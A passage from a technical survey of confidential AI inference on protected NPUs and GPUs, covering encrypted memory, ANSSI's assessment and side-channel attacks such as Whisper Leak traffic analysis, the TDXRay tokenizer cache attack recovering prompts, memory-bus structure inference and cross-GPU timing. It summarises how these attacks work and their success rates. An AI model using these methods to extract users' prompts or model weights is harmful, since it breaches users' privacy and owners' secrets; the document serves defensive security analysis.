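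Managing the metadata can slow the system down, especially if the main processor has to help. The NPU can avoid this with its own hardware address tables and several encryption circuits working in parallel. When encrypted data moves from the main processor's memory to the NPU's, the system has to recompute all the metadata if the two chips protect blocks of different sizes. If they use the same block size and agree on the physical addresses, the NPU can reuse the existing metadata. Part of that transfer can happen while the NPU is working on the prompt, so the user hardly notices it.

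This design needs a new chip. For an accelerator with no protection of its own, a designer can instead put a trusted controller on the PCIe connection. The controller decrypts what the model and data owners send, passes the plaintext to the accelerator, encrypts the results and blocks every other request from the host. Dhar and colleagues list an early example, HETEE, which puts a separate box on the server's PCIe network. This approach is attractive for a data centre with several brands of chip because the accelerators don't have to change.

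The controller moves the exposed part of the bus to the link between itself and the accelerator, where the data is in plaintext and a probe would bypass the protection. The two therefore need to share a sealed enclosure that erases its keys if someone opens it. The controller also needs its own fused key, signed firmware and attestation, and the user has to trust its manufacturer too.

Connections between accelerators must also be trusted if their traffic is unencrypted. On servers with eight Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, NVIDIA's protected mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs in plaintext. Someone who could tap those links might read intermediate results. Blackwell GPUs close this gap by encrypting NVLink traffic.

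### The French agency's judgement

ANSSI published its position on 17 October 2025, eleven days before Intel and AMD acknowledged TEE.fail. It concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against an administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. Users who face that threat should choose a provider they trust or run their own dedicated hardware in a controlled place. They can then add confidential computing as a further layer.

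The judgement rests mainly on three weaknesses. Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections over the past ten years, including by sending unexpected interrupts to a confidential VM to change what its software does. Customers cannot attest everything that runs in a VM on a public cloud. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models, even though the operator of a data centre can touch every machine in it. ANSSI adds that none of the main processor platforms has passed a Common Criteria evaluation, an internationally recognised security assessment, and that there is no suitable profile for such an evaluation.

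ANSSI recommends turning on confidential VMs where they are available, because they make it harder for other tenants and for malware with administrator rights to read memory. But it objects to treating them as a substitute for a trustworthy operator.

The paper is about the host's main processor, so it applies most directly to NVIDIA's design and to the parts of Google's that use confidential VMs. Some of its criticism does not apply to GuardAIn, which has no guest operating system for the host to interrupt and no VM firmware from the cloud provider. The rest still applies, because GuardAIn's users depend on closed firmware, a manufacturer and a chip that has had no independent evaluation. GuardAIn's claim to withstand physical access goes further than Intel and AMD promise, but Dhar and colleagues did not test it.

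The importance of ANSSI's conclusion depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Few people's prompts are valuable enough to justify opening a server and soldering a probe to it, but the weights of a leading model are, and a thief would need to succeed only once. A model provider that takes the warning seriously would therefore choose the data centre and its operator as carefully as the chip. For an ordinary user, confidential inference mainly protects against intruders and careless employees.

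## What the host learns without reading protected memory

Even if the NPU fully protects its memory, the host still delivers every encrypted request, starts every run and collects every encrypted answer, so it can record the size and timing of each. Some of this information is harmless, but researchers have used side channels to recover users' prompts almost word for word.

### Message lengths and timing

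Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. In GuardAIn, if each token takes four bytes and the authentication tag takes 16, an encrypted prompt of *L* bytes contains

*n* = (*L* − 16) / 4

tokens. A host that suspects a user of submitting a particular document can compare the lengths.

The NPU normally runs the model once for each token of the answer. In Dhar and colleagues' design, the host starts each run, so it can count the runs to estimate the answer's length. GuardAIn blocks profiling commands, but the host can still time each run with its own clock.

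Length and timing can reveal the subject of a conversation. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or studied an attacker who only watches encrypted network traffic while a chatbot streams its answer. They used a classifier to identify conversations on a chosen topic from the sizes and timing of the packets. Across 28 language models, it often scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) with the share of on-topic conversations it finds. Its precision stayed high even when other conversations outnumbered the on-topic ones by 10,000 to 1. A malicious host sees the same traffic and can also time the computation.

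Part of this leak comes from packet size. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers' explanation that ordinary web encryption keeps the ciphertext's size proportional to the plaintext's, so a longer word produces a longer packet. If GuardAIn returns the scores for all possible tokens, its timing still varies, but it avoids the size leak because the scores take up the same space whichever token scores highest.

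Methods that speed up a chatbot can make the leak worse. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. Predictable text arrives in bigger bursts because more guesses are right. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) showed that the resulting packet sizes and timings can reveal sensitive information about encrypted prompts and answers.

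One paper in Schneier's collection *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* proposes padding packets and sending tokens in groups. This may be enough against someone watching the network, but to protect against the host, the NPU would also have to spend the same time on short and long requests. If every answer took 500 runs, for example, a 100-token answer would need five times as much computation.

### Recovering prompts from memory accesses

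A program's memory accesses can reveal far more than its running time does. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026) presents an attack on language models inside Intel's TDX confidential VMs. The attacker controls the hypervisor but cannot decrypt the VM's memory.

The attack targets the tokenizer, which looks up pieces of the prompt in a table in memory and visits different entries depending on the text. The hypervisor manages the VM's memory and shares the processor's caches with the VM, so it can observe which parts of the table the tokenizer uses. The researchers first had to find the table's entries, which took about six hours and roughly 4,000 prompts of their own. They then needed to observe each victim's prompt only once.

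The tests covered 500 short questions on each of two models, and another language model cleaned up the recovered text. They also covered 500 invented personal profiles, without the clean-up.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles with complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
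| Profiles with the Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The tests ran llama.cpp in a single-core VM, on the assumption that the six-hour preparation had succeeded. A busy commercial server might be harder to observe. The models had only 1 billion parameters, but this matters less because the attack depends on the vocabulary, not the weights. The attack would also work if a protected GPU ran the model, since tokenization usually happens on the CPU.

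GuardAIn avoids this attack by tokenizing in the user's browser. In NVIDIA's design, the confidential VM would normally handle tokenization, and that VM can run on an Intel processor with TDX. Intel's threat model excludes such side channels and leaves developers to deal with them.

Developers can use a lookup table whose memory accesses are indistinguishable from one piece of text to another. Hornetz and colleagues found that this made lookups 52 to 369 times slower, but each token still took only microseconds, far less time than running the model. Removing the underlying cache leak would require changes to Intel's hardware. The researchers notified Intel in November 2025, along with Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

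Other parts of a language model might leak in similar ways. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, reports that nobody has systematically studied leaks inside TEEs from attention, the key-value cache or speculative decoding. The lack of published attacks on them is therefore only weak evidence that they are safe.

### The model's visible structure

Because the host builds GuardAIn's task list, it can see the order of the operations and the size of each operator binary. It also reserves memory for the inputs, weights and outputs, so their sizes are visible to it even if the model provider has disguised the layer names.

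The size of the output alone may identify the model family. At two bytes per score, one set of scores takes about 257 KB for Llama 3.2 but about 524 KB for Gemma 3, which has a larger vocabulary.

Leaking the model's architecture to the host does little harm to a provider that has fine-tuned a public model, although it may tell the host which model the provider started from. The leak is more serious for a provider with a secret architecture, because a competitor could copy the design without obtaining the weights.

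#### Access patterns on a memory bus

Hiding the task list would not necessarily hide the structure. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024), in *NeuroPlug*, consider an attacker who controls the operating system or hypervisor, or who can physically reach the memory bus. Encryption hides the data on the bus but not the addresses. The attacker can measure four things:

- The number of times the NPU reads the same data can reveal how many outputs a layer produces.
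- The amount of traffic between writing data and reading it back indicates the size of a layer.
- The total amount of data read indicates the number of inputs.
- The time between accesses helps to estimate the layer's dimensions.

Weights are easy to distinguish from intermediate results because the NPU reads weights but never changes them. When the NPU starts reading results it has just written, a new layer has probably begun. The attacker can turn these clues into equations and solve for each layer's dimensions.

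Earlier defences added dummy traffic. If *X* is the real traffic and *N* is the added noise, the attacker observes

*Y* = *X* + *N*

The model's structure does not change between runs, so the average of many measurements approaches *X* plus the average noise. If the designers built the average noise into the chip, a malicious insider could reveal it and the attacker could subtract it. Shrivastava and Sarangi broke all the earlier defences they examined with at most 60,000 runs, which they estimate would take no more than 8 to 10 hours on a real chip.

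NeuroPlug compresses the data as well, so the attacker observes

*Y* = *CX* + *N*

where *C* is the compression ratio, which the attacker does not know and which averaging does not remove. The settings for the noise are part of the model's secret key, so an insider at the chipmaker cannot leak them. The NPU packs the compressed data into blocks of equal size and spends the same time on each, which hides the size and timing of individual pieces.

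For VGG16, an image-recognition network, compression increased the number of structures the attacker would have to consider from about 10²⁶ to 10⁷⁰. In simulations, NeuroPlug was about 15% faster than its closest competitor because compression reduced memory traffic. The tests covered small image-recognition networks and no language models. The attacker can still tell when a network has skip connections, which pass data around one or more layers.

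NeuroPlug would add little to GuardAIn as long as the host's runtime receives the layer descriptions. It would be more useful on an NPU that has external memory and a task list that the host cannot read.

### Six data paths on the H100

NVIDIA's confidential mode hides more of the command stream than GuardAIn does, because the driver runs in a confidential VM. But the driver and the GPU still have to exchange messages through memory that the host can access. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu et al., MLSys 2026) traces six paths for these exchanges on an H100. The table separates what the paper observed from what an attacker might do with it.

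| Data path | What the researchers observed | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Encrypted contents, but plaintext headers and queue positions | The host infers some command types, or reorders, repeats or skips commands |
| Small memory transfers through that processor | Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes | The host estimates transfer sizes or activity |
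| Reports of memory errors | A visible pointer that changes with each new report | The host learns when an error occurs |
| Management of the shared address space | Unprotected queue positions and completion signals in a setup channel | The host redirects the GPU to other commands, though signatures may block altered ones |
| Erasure of freed memory | Readable but signed commands, and unprotected completion signals | The host watches erasures or tampers with the completion signals |
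| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on the GPU | Too little to judge, because the software is closed | Unknown |

Gu and colleagues count the leaks in the first, fourth and fifth paths as confirmed, and treat the transfer times and the error pointer as potential, low-risk problems. They did not recover a prompt or any weights through these paths, and they describe command manipulation as a possibility.

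The timing leak probably reveals little about a large model. The researchers recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one VM, none larger than 4,096 bytes. Together they could have carried at most 18 MB, about one thousandth the size of Llama 3 8B.

The more important gap is in what the researchers know about CUDA, which handles the weights, the user's data and the programs that process them. They saw the CUDA software obtain encryption keys but could not follow everything it did with them, so their description of how it should protect this data is partly informed speculation.

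The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security response team and recommended encrypting the headers and making transfer times less revealing. A preprint of *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* described the six paths in July 2025. The 2026 version mentions no reply from NVIDIA, but it notes that newer drivers have two separate keys for memory-erasing commands. One key signs the commands, and the other could encrypt them but is unused. The paper does not say whether NVIDIA added the keys in response to the findings.

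In GuardAIn, the host writes the task list, so it knows the list's contents without any leak. Task attestation and locking are meant to prevent later changes to the list.

### A timing channel between separate GPUs

Another customer may learn something about a model without controlling the host. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who rents one GPU in a server while the victim uses another. The attacker has no administrator rights and measures only how long its GPU takes to read its own data in the host's memory.

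These reads slow down when the victim's GPU writes to many different pages of host memory. The two GPUs have separate IOMMUs, but both IOMMUs look up addresses in tables that share a memory controller with the GPUs' data. The extra lookups appear to cause the delay. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned off address translation and returned when they turned it back on.

The attacker could estimate the length of the victim's answers from how long the slowdown lasted. When the attacker could separate one request from the next, the correlation between estimated and true lengths was as high as 0.99. Separating requests worked for only six of nine new server processes running the three larger models. The correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model's output determined where each answer ended.

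The attacker could sometimes tell whether the model had refused a request. The method worked well on one small model that gave short refusals, but was unreliable on Llama 3.1 8B. It failed on Mistral 7B, which usually answered the prohibited requests at full length.

Jain and colleagues say that timing attacks based on congestion reveal only coarse properties, such as a model's size or architecture. Whether a model refused a request is also a coarse property, but it reveals something about the user's private prompt.

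The attack needs sustained traffic of more than about 2 GB per second from the victim's GPU to host memory. Traffic can stay above that rate when a model is too large for the GPU and part of it stays in host memory. Song and colleagues found no leak from a common production setup, vLLM with LMCache, which sent its data in short bursts.

GuardAIn would be a poor target for this attack because returning Llama 3's scores at 20 tokens per second would transfer only about 5 MB per second. A server operator can nearly eliminate the signal by assigning customers to GPUs with separate memory controllers. A malicious host already carries the victim's requests and answers, so it would not need this channel.

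### Why threat models exclude these attacks

Gu and colleagues give the usual reason for excluding denial of service, which is that an attacker who controls the host can stop the service at will.

The case for excluding side channels is more practical. A designer can list and block the commands that read memory, but cannot easily list every physical effect of a computation. Fixing some leaks also requires new hardware. Jain and colleagues also exclude side channels, arguing that these attacks usually reveal indirect information and require strong assumptions about what the attacker can schedule or observe.

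Those assumptions are reasonable for an ordinary customer, but a malicious host can satisfy them deliberately because it schedules the work, chooses what else runs on the machine and can measure the card's power supply.

### What repeated runs add

A host that can stop and restart inference can also collect many measurements. If the noise in each measurement is independent and has standard deviation *σ*, the noise in the average of *n* measurements is

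*σ* / √*n*

If a signal is one hundredth as large as the noise in a single run, averaging 10,000 runs reduces the noise to about the size of the signal. At one second per run, that takes less than three hours. A reliable result would need more runs, but a host can keep measuring for weeks.

The weights are the easiest secret to measure repeatedly because they stay the same. The cloud provider can sign up as a customer and submit as many chosen prompts as the service allows. An ordinary matrix multiplication should take nearly the same time whatever values the matrices hold, but its power use may depend more on those values. Dhar and colleagues report no power measurements on the 910A, so the risk of leakage through power use on that chip is unknown.

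A user's prompt normally passes through the NPU only once, but the host might replay it within the same session, or discard the answer and wait for the user to try again. New session keys would change the ciphertext but not the computation on the prompt.

The host can restart the card to get more chances to observe operations that use the card's permanent root key. TEE.fail recovered a signing key on an Intel machine from a single operation, so some attacks do not need repetition.

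Numbering requests would let the NPU refuse replays. In GuardAIn, the model provider takes part in every new key exchange, so it can also notice frequent restarts and stop supplying the model. Neither measure prevents the host from learning from genuine user requests.

### Which exclusions matter for confidentiality

Denial of service does not compromise confidentiality if every failure leaves the secrets protected. The NPU must stop when a check fails and erase any plaintext before it restores the host's access. The user's software must not respond to an outage by sending the same prompt to an unprotected service, because the host could then obtain the prompt by making the confidential service fail.

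A threat model that excludes side channels does not promise to protect what the host learns through them. Exposing a model's structure may be acceptable if its architecture is public. Exposing message lengths may be acceptable to a user whose subject is not sensitive, but *Whisper Leak* shows why it may not be for someone asking about an illness or a legal problem.

A host that cannot read protected memory can still learn a user's prompt through a side channel, which defeats confidential inference for that user. A provider that excludes side channels from its threat model should therefore claim only that the host cannot read protected memory, unless it has tested what the host can infer from the complete service.
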